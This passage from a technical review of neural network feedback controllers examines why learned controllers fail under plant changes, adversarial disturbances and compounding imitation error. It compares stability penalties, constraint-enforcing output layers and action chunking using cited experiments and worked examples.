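The straight line does best for weak inputs and worst for strong ones. Because the gain shrinks in size between $b = 1$ and $b = 2$, the line crosses zero at about $b = 6.5$, and beyond that the controller pushes the state away from equilibrium. The constant gains remain stable for large $b$ in this model, although a delay or a sampling interval would limit them too. All three fail for negative $b$, because training only on positive $b$ provides no example in which the gain should change sign.

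Training data can also fail to determine how a network extrapolates, even within a range that looks familiar. Xu and colleagues proved that their wide ReLU networks learn a linear function everywhere if the training data cover all directions from the origin. When they held one input constant in training, the error outside the training data was much larger. For example, if every training plant has the same mass, the data do not determine how the gain should respond to a change in mass.

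They also found that networks extrapolate better when the designer builds the nonlinear part of the task into the architecture or the inputs. For the scalar regulator, division by $b$ causes the trouble. A network could instead learn the product $bk = -(a + \sqrt{a^2 + b^2})$, and the controller could divide by $b$ afterwards. This product is exactly linear along every ray from the origin in the plane of $a$ and $b$, a form that ReLU networks can match outside their data. This design is inferred from the theory and has not been tested, and it requires an accurate value of $b$.

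### Why an accurate network can be unstable

A network that maps states to inputs can closely match a good controller and still fail to stabilise even the plant it was trained on. Stability near the equilibrium depends on the slope of the network's output, which can be wrong even when the output values are nearly right.

The controller $u = -2x$ stabilises the plant $x' = x + u$. If a network instead returns $-2x + 0.01\sin(200x)$, its error never exceeds 0.01, but its slope at zero is 0 instead of −2. The closed loop becomes $x' = -x + 0.01\sin(200x)$, and small deviations from zero grow at a rate of +1. They stop growing when the state is about 0.0095 from zero, so the effect is small. A network that outputs the gain itself avoids this problem, because an error $e$ in the gain changes the closed-loop coefficient $a + bk$ by only $be$.

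Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang showed in *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability* (2021) that the damage can be much worse. Their plant had two inputs and 64 states, and approximated an unstable fluid-like equation. They trained networks to imitate optimal control inputs from 8 to 128 optimal trajectories, and repeated each setting ten times with new data and new initial weights. They then simulated each controller from 100 starting states at the edge of the training region and counted it as a failure if any trajectory did not settle.

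More accurate networks were more stable on average, but some very accurate standard networks still failed. In one simulation, the state followed the optimal trajectory closely for about 15 units of time and then became unstable. A separate eigenvalue test at the equilibrium showed that standard networks needed high accuracy to be even locally stable.

Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues offer a partial explanation. If the largest error anywhere in the region is small enough, every trajectory that starts close enough to the equilibrium ends near it, within a distance proportional to that error. But a test set gives only the largest error at the sampled states, and theirs contained 66,060 points. If dangerous errors occupied one millionth of the region, that many points drawn independently and uniformly would still miss them with a probability of about 94%. Their points were not independent because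 they came from whole trajectories, which makes the test set's estimate of the largest error even less reliable.

Their remedy builds a linear quadratic regulator into the controller. Leaving aside limits on the input, and placing the equilibrium at zero, one version is

$$u(x) = -Kx + N(x) - N(0)$$

where $-K$ is the regulator's gain and $N$ is the network. Subtracting $N(0)$ ensures that the goal state is an equilibrium. Every controller of this type, and of a related type that learns the gradient of the optimal cost, stabilised all 100 trajectories, including those with low accuracy. Training still affects the slope at zero, however, because the network adds its own slope to $-K$.

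Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2022) removed that dependence in a follow-up, *Neural Network Optimal Feedback Control with Guaranteed Local Stability*, by also subtracting the network's linear part at the equilibrium. The slope is then exactly $-K$ for any weights, so the controller is locally stable even when training has gone badly. They tested it on a simulated fixed-wing drone with 13 state variables. Most standard networks failed to stabilise the drone, including well-trained ones. The new controllers did clearly better, but they too had difficulty from starting states far from the equilibrium, where matching the slope does not guarantee stability.

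Neither study used a stability penalty or changed the plant, so accurate imitation can fail without any shift in parameters. The local guarantee also depends on the plant, because the designer computes $K$ from a linear model of it. A linear quadratic regulator tolerates some error in that model. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues cite a classical result that the regulator still stabilises the linear plant when its gain is multiplied by any factor above one half. If a change in the plant cuts the effect of every input by more than half, the result no longer applies.

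### Tests on changed plants

Gama and Sojoudi (2021), in *Distributed Linear-Quadratic Control with Graph Neural Networks*, tested whether penalties help when the plant changes. Their plant was a network of 50 connected units, each of which computed its input from information its neighbours passed on. After training, they added random noise to the matrices that describe the plant, changing each matrix by at most a distance $\varepsilon$.

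The penalties applied to properties of the controller rather than to instability itself. A size penalty limited how much the controller could amplify the state. A Lipschitz penalty limited how sharply its response varied with the pattern of connections between units. A third version used both penalties, each at half weight.

| Penalty in training | Share of stable trajectories on changed plants |
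|---|---|
| Size | 100% for $\varepsilon$ below 0.05, 90% at 0.1 |
| Both at half weight | 100% at 0.01, then falling rapidly |
| Lipschitz | about 92% at 0.01, about 80% at 0.1 |
| None | 55% |

The size penalty worked best, as Gama and Sojoudi had predicted from theory. They prove that the loop is stable if $\|A\| + C\|B\| < 1$, where $C$ is the controller's size, and $\|A\|$ and $\|B\|$ measure how strongly the plant amplifies its state and its input. The training plant had $\|A\| = 0.995$ and $\|B\| = 1$, so $C$ must be below 0.005. If $\|A\|$ rises by 0.005, no controller can satisfy the condition. The condition is very conservative, since loops trained with the size penalty stayed stable in the experiment under perturbations up to ten times as large.

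The table's result covers only controllers trained on a plant that returned to zero without any control. A weaker controller is less able to destabilise such a plant. If a plant is unstable without control, however, the gain must exceed a minimum size, and a size penalty pushes it towards that minimum. Gama and Sojoudi did stabilise a mildly unstable plant with $\|A\| = 1.01$, but did not run the perturbation test on controllers trained on it. Their simulations also lasted just 50 steps. A deviation that grows by 1% per step is only 64% larger by then, so a slow instability could have gone unnoticed.

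Training on a range of plants can also fail. *Learning to Adapt* (Cao, Shen and Quan, 2026) starts from D-learning, a method that trains a controller, a Lyapunov function $V$ and a third network that estimates how fast $V$ changes. The losses for the controller and for $V$ contain hinge penalties, while the third network is fitted by squared error. When the physical parameters of a pendulum, a car and a small drone were varied during training, plain D-learning failed to converge reliably on any of the three. On the drone it performed well for two rounds, then its success rate fell to zero. The controller received the state but not the plant's parameters, so one control law had to suit every plant in the range.

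Reptile-D-learning is designed to find weights that adapt quickly to a new plant, rather than weights that suit every plant. It repeatedly samples several plants, trains a copy of the networks briefly on each, and moves the shared weights towards the average of the copies. After training on pendulums with masses from 0.5 to 2, the controller reached stable performance on a pendulum with a mass of 3 in five rounds of adaptation, while plain D-learning had not matched it after 20. On a drone with 1.5 times its normal mass and inertia, Reptile-D-learning reached in ten steps a level of performance that took D-learning trained for that drone about 50.

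Cao and colleagues classify both tests as outside the training distribution, but neither is far outside it. They varied the drone's parameters by up to 50% in training, so a factor of 1.5 is at the edge of the range. For a standard pendulum, the torque per radian needed to overcome gravity is proportional to mass times length. This product is 3 for the test pendulum, which has a length of 1, and the training range included products up to 4. The test pendulum also had more friction than those in training, which helps it settle.

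They prove that $V$ still decreases after the plant changes if the change raises the rate of change of $V$ by less than the controller's margin. For larger changes they rely on adaptation, for which they give no stability proof. Adaptation also needs trajectories from the new plant, and the controller used to collect the first ones may be unstable on that plant.

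## Measured failure rates of penalty-trained and constraint-enforcing controllers

Tang and colleagues measured how often a stability penalty fails on changed plants, and whether an output layer that enforces the stability condition does better. They trained a network with two layers of 64 ReLU units both with and without the output layer, using the same loss, which included the eigenvalue penalty. The version with the layer, LMI-Net, moves the network's output step by step towards a point that satisfies the matrix inequality.

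The layer is guaranteed to reach such a point only as the number of iterations approaches infinity. Tang and colleagues trained LMI-Net with 500 iterations, then ran it without retraining for 500 to 4,000. For comparison, they solved the problem for each plant with a standard numerical solver. All the plants had two states.

### Certificates for plants that are already stable

One of the two tasks involved no controller, and its plants were stable on their own. The network received $A$ and $B_w$ and returned the matrix $P$ of an invariant ellipsoid, which it was trained to make as small as possible. The training plants had eigenvalues between −5 and −0.5, and the entries of $B_w$ were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Of the two shifted sets, one had slower plants, with eigenvalues between −0.5 and −0.05, and the other kept the training eigenvalues but raised the standard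 deviation of the entries of $B_w$ to 3. The table gives the share of plants for which the output violated the inequality.

| Method | Training plants | Slower plants | Larger disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 12.0% | 94.4% | 77.7% |
| LMI-Net, 500 iterations | 12.9% | 2.8% | 26.0% |
| LMI-Net, 1,000 | 4.9% | 1.4% | 12.7% |
| LMI-Net, 2,000 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% |
| LMI-Net, 3,000 | 0% | 0% | 0.3% |
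| LMI-Net, 4,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Solver | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A scalar version of the task suggests why the slower plants caused so many violations. For the plant $x' = -sx + bw$ with $V = px^2$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the inequality holds only if

$$p \le \frac{0.1\,(2s - 0.1)}{b^2}$$

With $b = 1$, this limit lies between 0.09 and 0.99 for the training plants and between 0 and 0.09 for the slower ones. For the same $b$, every slower plant therefore needs a $p$ below the limit for any training plant, so a network that keeps returning values typical of training will fail on almost all the slower plants. Tripling $b$ divides the limit by nine, which causes the same problem in the set with larger disturbances. Training also favours small ellipsoids, which have a large $p$, so it pushes the output towards the limit and leaves little room for error.

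The plants are stable whatever matrix the network returns, so none of these failures is an instability. In each case, the network's matrix does not give a valid bound on how far disturbances can push the state. An engineer who trusted an invalid ellipsoid might place a safety limit too close to the equilibrium.

With 500 iterations, LMI-Net violated the inequality on training plants slightly more often than the penalty network did. It outperformed the penalty network on those plants only when it ran more iterations than in training. With 4,000 iterations, it took 1.5 to 7.6 milliseconds per plant, compared with 53 to 72 milliseconds for the solver.

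### Gains for unstable plants

The other task was to find a gain and an ellipsoid together. The shift changed the range of eigenvalue magnitudes from 0.1–1.0 to 0.3–1.5, and it also changed how many unstable eigenvalues the plants had. Because the signs were random in training, about a quarter of the training plants were stable without control, half had one unstable eigenvalue and a quarter had two. Every shifted plant had exactly one. The distributions of $B$ and $B_w$ stayed the same.

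| Method | Violations, training | Violations, shifted | Unstable, training | Unstable, shifted | Time per shifted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 46.6% | 79.2% | 3.2% | 56.7% | 0.006 ms |
| LMI-Net, 500 iterations | 3.2% | 14.6% | 0% | 0.6% | 0.33 ms |
| LMI-Net, 1,000 | 1.2% | 9.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.66 ms |
| LMI-Net, 2,000 | 0.6% | 5.6% | 0% | 0% | 1.32 ms |
| LMI-Net, 3,000 | 0% | 4.5% | 0% | 0% | 1.97 ms |
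| LMI-Net, 4,000 | 0% | 3.4% | 0% | 0% | 2.63 ms |
| Solver | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5.07 ms |

For the penalty network, the shift multiplied the violation rate by 1.7 and the instability rate by 18. Every unstable loop violates the inequality, so instabilities made up about 7% of the violations on training plants and 72% on shifted plants. Without control, about 75% of the training plants and all of the shifted plants would be unstable.

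The change in the mix of plants explains little of the increase. Even if all the unstable loops in training came from the half of the plants with one unstable eigenvalue, only 6.4% of the loops in that half would be unstable.

A similar calculation indicates that most of the new failures involve plants with a magnitude above 1.0. If the magnitudes in the shifted set are uniformly distributed, as in training, about 34% of its plants have both magnitudes within the training range. Comparable plants made up about 30% of the training set, so at most 10.6% of them had unstable loops there. At that rate, they would contribute no more than 3.6 of the 56.7 percentage points, and the network must have failed to stabilise about 80% of the other plants.

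That is a high rate for eigenvalues at most 50% larger than those in training. Weak inputs alone would not produce it, because in the scalar model a 50% increase in $a$ raised the failure rate only from 8% to 12%. Poor extrapolation by the network is a more likely cause.

The estimate assumes that the network does as well on new plants from the training range as on the training plants. Tang and colleagues label the unshifted results as coming from the training dataset and give no separate rate for new plants from the same range, so overfitting may account for part of the increase.

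The samples also appear to be small. All eight nonzero rates for the shifted set are consistent with a sample of 178 plants. If so, 0.6% is a single plant, and the sampling error on the 56.7% is about seven points either way. That error is far too small to explain the gap between the two networks, but the paper gives only one figure per method and doesn't report how much the rates vary across repeated training runs.

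LMI-Net stabilised every plant in both sets once it ran at least 1,000 iterations, but it took longer to produce valid certificates. After 4,000 iterations, 3.4% of the shifted plants still had no valid certificate, although the solver found one for every plant. This count includes violations of any size, so the remaining violations may be tiny, but the proof of invariance requires the inequality to hold exactly.

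A designer could check each output before using it, with an eigenvalue calculation on a small matrix, and call the solver when the check fails. Based on the measured times, LMI-Net at 500 iterations would average about 1.1 milliseconds per shifted plant this way, and the penalty network about 4.0. Both would be faster than the solver alone, and the check would reject any invalid certificate. These averages exclude the time for the check, and nobody has tested the combination on these plants.

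For plants this small, the time saved may not matter. If time is in seconds, a deviation with an eigenvalue of 1.5 grows by less than 1% in the five milliseconds the solver needs, so an engineer could solve the exact problem whenever the plant changes. A fast network would be more useful for larger plants, which Tang and colleagues leave to future work.

The networks and the solver also received the true matrices of each shifted plant. The experiment therefore tests whether a network can compute a good gain for an unfamiliar plant whose parameters are known exactly. If a motor weakens and nobody measures the change, all the methods receive outdated matrices, and these failure rates no longer apply.

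### Other weights, more data and larger networks

The 56.7% comes from a small network with one penalty weight, and other choices might do much better. *Constrained Performance Boosting Control for Nonlinear Systems* (Giacomelli, Saccani and colleagues, 2025) varied the weight on a penalty for breaking a speed limit, using a controller that steered a simulated robot past an obstacle. As the weight rose from 1 to 1,000,000, the total violation over 50 test runs fell from 1,218 to 0.75, while the control cost roughly doubled. The largest weight was also the only one that led to a collision. The form of the controller keeps the loop stable for any weight, so the experiment doesn't test stability penalties. But if they behave similarly, a test with a single weight can make penalty training look much better or worse than it is.

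More data can also reduce violations. Wu and Drgoňa trained a controller for an unstable linear plant with a penalty for approaching the state limits. The share of test trajectories that violated the constraints fell steadily as the training set grew, and reached zero at a size of 100. They tested only one plant and did not shift its parameters.

Larger networks can control many plants reliably if the changes are small. Bin Mohaya and AL-Sunni (2026), in *Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers*, trained a single transformer to imitate linear quadratic regulators for a collection of linear plants. They observed no unstable runs in 9,675 simulations of 28 plants, including tests with plant parameters changed by up to 10%. The transformer uses a short history of states instead of the plant's matrices. Plants outside the training collection needed some further training, and a 10% change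 is much milder than the shift in the LMI-Net experiment. Tang and colleagues did not try training on eigenvalues up to 1.5, which would be a simple remedy for that shift.

An output layer described as a hard constraint can fail as often as a penalty when its assumptions do not hold. *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared several output layers on a simulated vehicle that had to avoid three obstacles, averaging results over five training runs. A network trained with a penalty weight of 100 violated the constraints in 2.67% of test cases, and HardNet, an existing layer for enforcing linear constraints, violated them in 2.97%. HardNet's guarantee requires the constraints to be linearly independent, which is impossible when there are more constraints than inputs, as in this task. Two newer layers without that requirement, CAffNet and CAffNet-Lite,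 had no violations. The constraints in this comparison concerned collisions and input limits rather than stability.

### Adversarial disturbances

In earlier work, Donti and colleagues compared neural controllers with and without an enforced stability condition on five simulated systems. Two were synthetic, each with five states and three inputs. The others were a cart balancing a pole, a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, and a small electricity grid with a storage device and a solar inverter.

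The disturbance $w$ could take any value that satisfied $\|w\| \le \|Cx + Du\|$ for known matrices $C$ and $D$. Because this limit grows with the state, the disturbance can act like a change in the plant, unlike one with a fixed maximum size. In the scalar loop $x' = -0.5x + w$ with the limit $|w| \le 0.8|x|$, setting $w = 0.8x$ gives $x' = 0.3x$, which is unstable.

Donti and colleagues tested each controller under ordinary and adversarial disturbances. For the adversarial tests, they used a separate neural network for each controller to generate the disturbances, adjusting it every ten steps to maximise the controller's cost over the next 40 steps. This search can miss the worst disturbance, so a controller that passes the test may still fail under a worse one.

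They trained the neural controllers in two ways, with a planner that used the true dynamics and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They trained each controller with and without the projection onto inputs that make $V$ fall fast enough. They also tested a standard linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a robust LQR designed with a matrix inequality, and adversarial reinforcement learning, in which the controller trains against an opponent that chooses disturbances. The table gives the average quadratic cost over 50 runs, first for ordinary disturbances and then for adversarial ones.

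| Controller | Synthetic, $D = 0$ | Synthetic, $D \ne 0$ | Cart-pole | Quadrotor | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LQR | 373 / unstable | 278 / unstable | 36.3 / unstable | 5.4 / unstable | 4.59 / unstable |
| Planner | 16 / unstable | 15 / unstable | 3.6 / unstable | 2.5 / 545.7 | 0.60 / unstable |
| PPO | 21 / unstable | 82 / unstable | 7.2 / 172.1 | 7.7 / 137.6 | 0.61 / unstable |
| Adversarial learning | 27 / unstable | 147 / unstable | 8.3 / 41.2 | 12.2 / 63.1 | 0.67 / 2.17 |
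| Robust LQR | 253 / 1,009 | 199 / 1,900 | 10.2 / 42.2 | 13.8 / 64.8 | 0.73 / 0.99 |
| Projected planner | 69 / 1,111 | 69 / 1,855 | 9.7 / 50.0 | 11.0 / 25.7 | 0.61 / 7.68 |
| Projected PPO | 33 / 2,321 | 80 / 1,669 | 8.4 / 16.3 | 8.3 / 26.5 | 0.61 / 8.91 |

Both projected controllers and the robust LQR stayed stable on all five systems. A robust predictive controller, which is not in the table, had the same ordinary costs as the robust LQR but became unstable on the quadrotor under attack. Donti and colleagues attribute the instability to numerical problems.

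Each unprojected network started from the robust LQR, which is provably stable under every permitted disturbance, and added a learned correction to its gain. Training the networks for ordinary performance removed this robustness, and they became unstable under attack early in training.

Under ordinary disturbances, projection multiplied the planner-trained controller's control cost by 2.7 to 4.6 on four of the systems and raised it by about 2% on the grid. It raised the PPO controller's cost by at most 57%, and slightly lowered it on one synthetic system. Both projected controllers had a lower cost than the robust LQR on every system under these disturbances.

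Under attack on the grid, the projected controllers had a quadratic cost about eight to nine times that of the robust LQR. Their cost was also higher than that of adversarial learning, which has no stability guarantee. The projection ensures that $V$ falls at a minimum rate, but it does not ensure a low quadratic cost.

The projection also increased running time, by at most about 20% on the quadrotor and on the synthetic system with $D = 0$. On the other three systems, the projected controllers took 13 to 31 times as long to run as the unprojected ones. Training PPO on the synthetic system with $D \ne 0$ took 19 hours with the projection and less than two without it.

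Donti and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the limit on the disturbance did not depend on the state. No method went unstable, and the unprojected planner had the lowest cost both with and without an adversary. The projection's stability advantage therefore depends on disturbances that can act like changes in the plant.

None of the unprojected networks had a stability penalty in its loss. The quadratic cost discourages large states, but training computed it under the ordinary dynamics. The experiment therefore compares an enforced stability condition with training for performance alone, and a network trained with a penalty might have stayed stable under more of the attacks. The closest substitute is adversarial learning, which exposes the controller to hostile disturbances during training, and the controller trained this way went unstable on two of the five systems.

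## How feedback carries the system away from its training data

A learned controller can leave its training data even when the plant and the disturbances stay the same, because each input it applies helps determine the next state it receives. A network that labels photographs doesn't affect which photograph comes next, so its error rate stays the same as long as the photographs come from the same source. In a control loop, a small error moves the state, and the network may have little training data for the state that follows. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp, after which the robot has to act on a view that no demonstration contained.

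Whether the deviation then dies out depends on the loop. Suppose a network imitates a good controller, the expert, on a plant with one state, and let $d$ be the distance between the network's trajectory and the expert's. If the expert's loop halves any deviation at each step and the network's output is wrong by 0.01, then at worst $d^+ = 0.5d + 0.01$, and $d$ never exceeds 0.02. However, the figure of 0.01 comes from the states the expert visited. If the network's error grows by 0.6 for each unit of distance from those states, the worst case becomes

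$$d^+ = 0.5d + 0.01 + 0.6d = 1.1d + 0.01$$

and $d$ reaches about 11.6 after 50 steps. A test on the expert's states would report an error of 0.01 in both cases. The usual name for this process is compounding error, and *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it as errors that lead to unfamiliar observations, which in turn lead to further errors.

### Exponential growth with a stable plant and a stable expert

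Compounding error can grow exponentially even under conditions that look favourable, as Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved. In their setting, a learning method receives $n$ recorded trajectories of a smooth, deterministic expert. It does not know the plant's equations and cannot try out its controller before use. The plant satisfies a strong form of stability, both on its own and with the expert in the loop. For any two starting states and any two sequences of inputs,

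$$\|x_{t+1} - x'_{t+1}\| \le C\rho^t\,\|x_1 - x'_1\| + C\sum_{k=1}^{t}\rho^{t-k}\,\|u_k - u'_k\|$$

with $C \ge 1$ and $\rho$ between 0 and 1. The effect of a different start fades exponentially, and so does the effect of any past difference in the inputs.

The theorem covers what Simchowitz and colleagues call simple controllers. The output of such a controller depends only on the current state and varies smoothly with it, and any random noise in the output has the same distribution at every state. In the family of problems they construct, a learning method can bring the error on the expert's own states down to the order of $\varepsilon_n = n^{-s/k}$, where $s$ and $k$ describe the smoothness and the dimension of the function to be learned. But for every method that returns simple controllers, the family contains a problem on which the cost of running the controller for $H$ steps exceeds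 the expert's by at least a constant times

$$\min\left(1.05^H\varepsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{ML^2}\right)$$

where $L$ and $M$ limit the slope and the curvature of the controller. With $s = k = 2$, for example, $\varepsilon_n$ is $1/n$. Making the task 100 steps longer then multiplies the first term by about 130, and offsetting that takes 130 times as many demonstrations.

The result holds regardless of how the method uses the demonstrations, so it covers offline reinforcement learning as well as plain imitation. It is a worst-case result and does not show how common such problems are in practice.

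Earlier theory found at most polynomial growth with $H$. That theory measures how often the imitator chooses exactly the expert's action, which is reasonable for discrete actions such as chess moves. Simchowitz and colleagues show that a method can learn a continuous control law to within $1/n$ and still almost never output exactly the expert's action.

### Two plants with identical demonstrations

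The proof rests on a pair of linear plants, $x^+ = A_ix + u$, each with two states, two inputs and its own expert, $u = K_ix$. The matrices depend on a parameter $\mu$ between 0 and 1/2. At $\mu = 1/2$ they are

$$A_1 = \begin{bmatrix} 1.5 & 0.75 \\ -0.75 & 0 \end{bmatrix},\quad K_1 = \begin{bmatrix} -1.5 & -0.75 \\ 0.75 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

$$A_2 = \begin{bmatrix} -0.875 & 0.75 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix},\quad K_2 = \begin{bmatrix} 0.875 & -0.75 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

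Both plants are stable without control. The first has the eigenvalue 0.75 twice, and the second has eigenvalues of −0.875 and 0. Each expert brings the state of its own plant to zero in one step, because $A_1 + K_1$ and $A_2 + K_2$ are both zero.

Suppose every demonstration starts with the first state at zero. The second columns of $K_1$ and $K_2$ are equal, so both experts apply the same input, and the state of both plants goes to zero. The recordings are identical. They determine the second column of the gain but contain no information about the first column.

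Choosing the wrong expert is disastrous. The matrix $A_1 + K_2$ has an eigenvalue of 2.375 and $A_2 + K_1$ has one of −2.375, so a deviation more than doubles at every step. A compromise between the experts also fails. Any linear gain that matches the demonstrations has the form

$$K = \begin{bmatrix} p & -0.75 \\ q & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

and the closed loops $A_1 + K$ and $A_2 + K$ have the eigenvalues $1.5 + p$ and $p - 0.875$, with the other eigenvalue zero in each case. These two numbers differ by 2.375 whatever $p$ is, so at least one of them has a size of 1.1875 or more. The best choice, $p = -0.3125$, makes both plants unstable at exactly that rate. Over 40 steps, a deviation grows by a factor of about 970. Simchowitz and colleagues state a weaker bound, which at $\mu = 1/2$ gives growth of 1.125 per step.

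A gain of zero would leave both plants stable, but it does not match the demonstrations. The instability therefore comes from accurate imitation in the one direction that the data cover. A stability penalty evaluated only on the demonstrated states would not detect it, because every matching gain sends those states to zero in one step, so any Lyapunov function falls at every sample. A penalty at other states could reveal the problem, but computing it requires the next state $x^+$, and hence a model of the plant. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that if the plant were known, a method could consider only stabilising controllers and so avoid the exponential growth.

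The argument also holds only if the gain matches the data closely. If the entry −0.75 in $K$ changes to −0.68, then setting $p = -0.3125$ and $q = -3$ stabilises both plants. The resulting controller has a small mismatch with the data and responds steeply in the direction without data, which is why the limit $1/(ML^2)$ in the theorem shrinks as the permitted slope rises. Finding these values required knowing both candidate plants.

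In demonstrations like these, the first coordinate of the state stays at zero, so the feedback loop has no deviation to amplify. The full construction therefore adds a second region of starting states, where the expert's input follows a nonlinear function that no finite set of recordings determines exactly. From this region, the expert moves the state straight to zero. The imitator's input is slightly wrong, so it leaves a small error in the first coordinate, which the loop then amplifies.

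### Acting in chunks

Simchowitz and colleagues trained networks on a four-state version of this construction with 8,192 demonstrations. They set $\mu$ to 1/8, which makes the instability milder, and ran the controllers for up to 32 steps. As training continued, the loss on held-out expert data fell while the largest deviation in actual runs rose. Judging from the linear pair, this may be because a network that returns almost no input leaves a stable plant stable, and the network loses this protection as it fits the demonstrations more closely. Random inputs gave larger errors at first, but these did not accumulate, and random inputs eventually outperformed every learned controller.

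Diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random one, did better than ordinary networks. They improved further when they predicted four or eight actions at a time and executed them all before measuring the state again. This practice, called action chunking, avoided exponential growth of errors.

A scalar example shows how chunks can help. Suppose the true plant is $x^+ = -0.8x + u$, but the controller has learned to act as if it were $x^+ = 0.8x + u$. It applies $u = -0.8x$, which would bring the state to zero if the learned dynamics were correct. The state instead becomes $-1.6x$, and if the controller reacts at every step, the deviation grows by 60% each time. If it plans four inputs at once, the last three are zero, because under the learned dynamics the first input already brings the state to zero. The deviation over the four steps is then 1.6, 1.28,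 1.02 and 0.82 times its original size. Each chunk ends closer to zero than it began, so the loop is stable. With chunks of three, the loop would be unstable, because each chunk would end with a deviation 1.02 times the one it started with.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this idea in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. If the plant is stable on its own and the controller stabilises the plant model implicit in its predictions, then long enough chunks make the real loop stable, even if that model is wrong. The required length grows only logarithmically with the problem's constants, but it also increases as the plant's own decay becomes slower. In a simulated task where a robot arm hangs up a tool, executing somewhat longer chunks greatly improved success, while predicting more actions without executing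 them made much less difference.

The theorem does not apply to plants that are unstable on their own, because their errors do not shrink between the controller's observations. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, chunking made performance far worse.

The stability assumption may often fail even on robot arms. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) tested it on twelve simulated manipulation tasks. At each state, Goyal added a small error to one action, about as large as the trained controller's typical error, and measured whether the resulting deviation grew or shrank over up to 24 steps. At most states, the rate of growth or decay was too small or too uncertain to classify. Among the rest, growth was more common than decay, and letting the controller react at every step rarely turned growth into clear decay.

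The growth was usually mild. In recorded demonstrations, the median rate was 0.009 per step on a task with a can and 0.017 on one with a square nut, or factors of about 1.2 and 1.5 over 24 steps. The rate was higher on the tool-hanging task, where Zhang and colleagues had attributed the benefit of chunks to the stability of the arm's low-level position controller. Much of the growth came early in the window, so extrapolating these rates to long runs would exaggerate the error. Chunking may therefore help for reasons other than stability.

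### Demonstrations that include recovery

For plants that are unstable without control, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a stronger negative result. Even if the expert stabilises the plant, for every method that learns only from the expert's trajectories there is a problem on which the method's error grows at least like $2^H\varepsilon_n$, until it reaches a constant. This holds even for controllers that are random, discontinuous or based on the whole history of states. The construction needs a plant with many states, at least 36 for a task of 40 steps. In one dimension, some unusual controllers can avoid this growth, for example by alternating between the gains that suit each of two possible plants.

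The remaining option is to change the data. Even plain imitation works, including on unstable plants, if the recorded states are sufficiently spread out. This means that the states have a probability density whose logarithm changes slowly over a convex region containing nearly all the data. Under this condition, for smooth controllers whose imitation error is already small, the error in operation is at most proportional to $H$ times the imitation error, plus a term for the data near or beyond the edge of the region. The demonstrations of the challenging pair violate this condition because they lie on a line and so have no density in the plane.

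If the imitator's error is at most $(1 - \rho)r/C$ everywhere within a distance $r$ of the expert's path, the imitator's trajectory stays within $r$ of that path. In the scalar example at the start of this section, this bound is $0.5r$, but the error was $0.01 + 0.6r$, which exceeds the bound for every $r$. When the training data are spread around the path, an error that grows this quickly with distance increases the training loss, so training can reduce the error.

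Zhang and colleagues produce the spread deliberately by adding random noise to the expert's input before it reaches the plant during some demonstrations. They record the input the expert intended, so the data show how the expert recovers from small deviations. With an equal mix of noisy and clean demonstrations, and under smoothness assumptions, the squared error over $T$ steps is at most of order $T$ times the imitation error. On HalfCheetah, this method did about as well as methods that collect data in several rounds, but recording the noisy inputs instead led to very poor performance. Adding noise may be undesirable on physical machines, and Zhang and colleagues give highly dexterous robots as an example.

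The best-known method that collects data in several rounds is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Engineers run the learned controller, ask the expert what it would have done in each state visited, add those answers to the data and train again. The data then cover the states that the learned controller reaches, but collecting them means running a controller that may be unstable. *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026) presents a method for steering cars in which only controllers with a stability certificate may collect new data. This makes the rounds safer, provided the certificate holds for the real vehicle.

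### The shift caused by deployment

Lippi estimates how far a trained network moves the state when engineers add it to a loop that already has a conventional controller. Let $\tilde\theta$ be the difference between the trained weights and the weights that would be best in operation. Close to the ideal trajectory, the state settles at a distance of about

$$\Delta x \approx (I - \Phi)^{-1}\Lambda\tilde\theta$$

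Here $\Lambda$ describes how the weights affect the next state, and $\Phi$ describes how the closed loop carries a deviation from one step to the next. According to the theorem, this shift is bounded, and it is nonzero whenever the error in the weights affects the plant. In one dimension, if the error in the weights moves the state by 0.01 per step, the total shift is 0.02 when $\Phi = 0.5$ and 0.2 when $\Phi = 0.95$.

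The bound requires every eigenvalue of $\Phi$ to lie inside the unit circle. Lippi justifies this by keeping the conventional controller in the loop as a stabilising baseline, with the network adding only a correction. But $\Phi$ also includes the slope of the network's output, so the condition is partly an assumption about the network, which can make the loop unstable despite the baseline if that slope is steep.

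The result is also local, which matters in Lippi's simulation of a stiffening joint:

$$x^+ = 1.05x + 0.15x^3 + u + w$$

The training data came from the joint following a wave with an amplitude of 0.3 radians, where the cubic term is only about 0.004. When the joint then had to follow a much larger wave with the network's weights fixed, it diverged in 64 of 100 runs. In the other 36, adding the network to the baseline reduced the mean squared tracking error from 0.204 to 0.122.

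A bounded shift can be dangerous partly because the baseline can stabilize the joint only within a limited range. With a target of zero and no network, that range ends at an unstable equilibrium at about 1.9 radians, beyond which the cubic term overcomes the baseline's restoring effect. A modest shift near that boundary can push the joint across it. However, the simulation does not isolate the effect of deployment, because the larger wave would take the joint into unfamiliar states even with a perfect network. Lippi's remedy is to keep training the network during operation.

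### Keeping the state where data exist

If networks are unreliable away from their training data, a controller could try to stay close to that data, but checking one input at a time may not be enough. Suppose it estimates the probability density $P(x,u)$ of the training states and inputs, and allows only inputs for which the density exceeds a threshold. An allowed input may still lead to a state where the density is below the threshold for every input.

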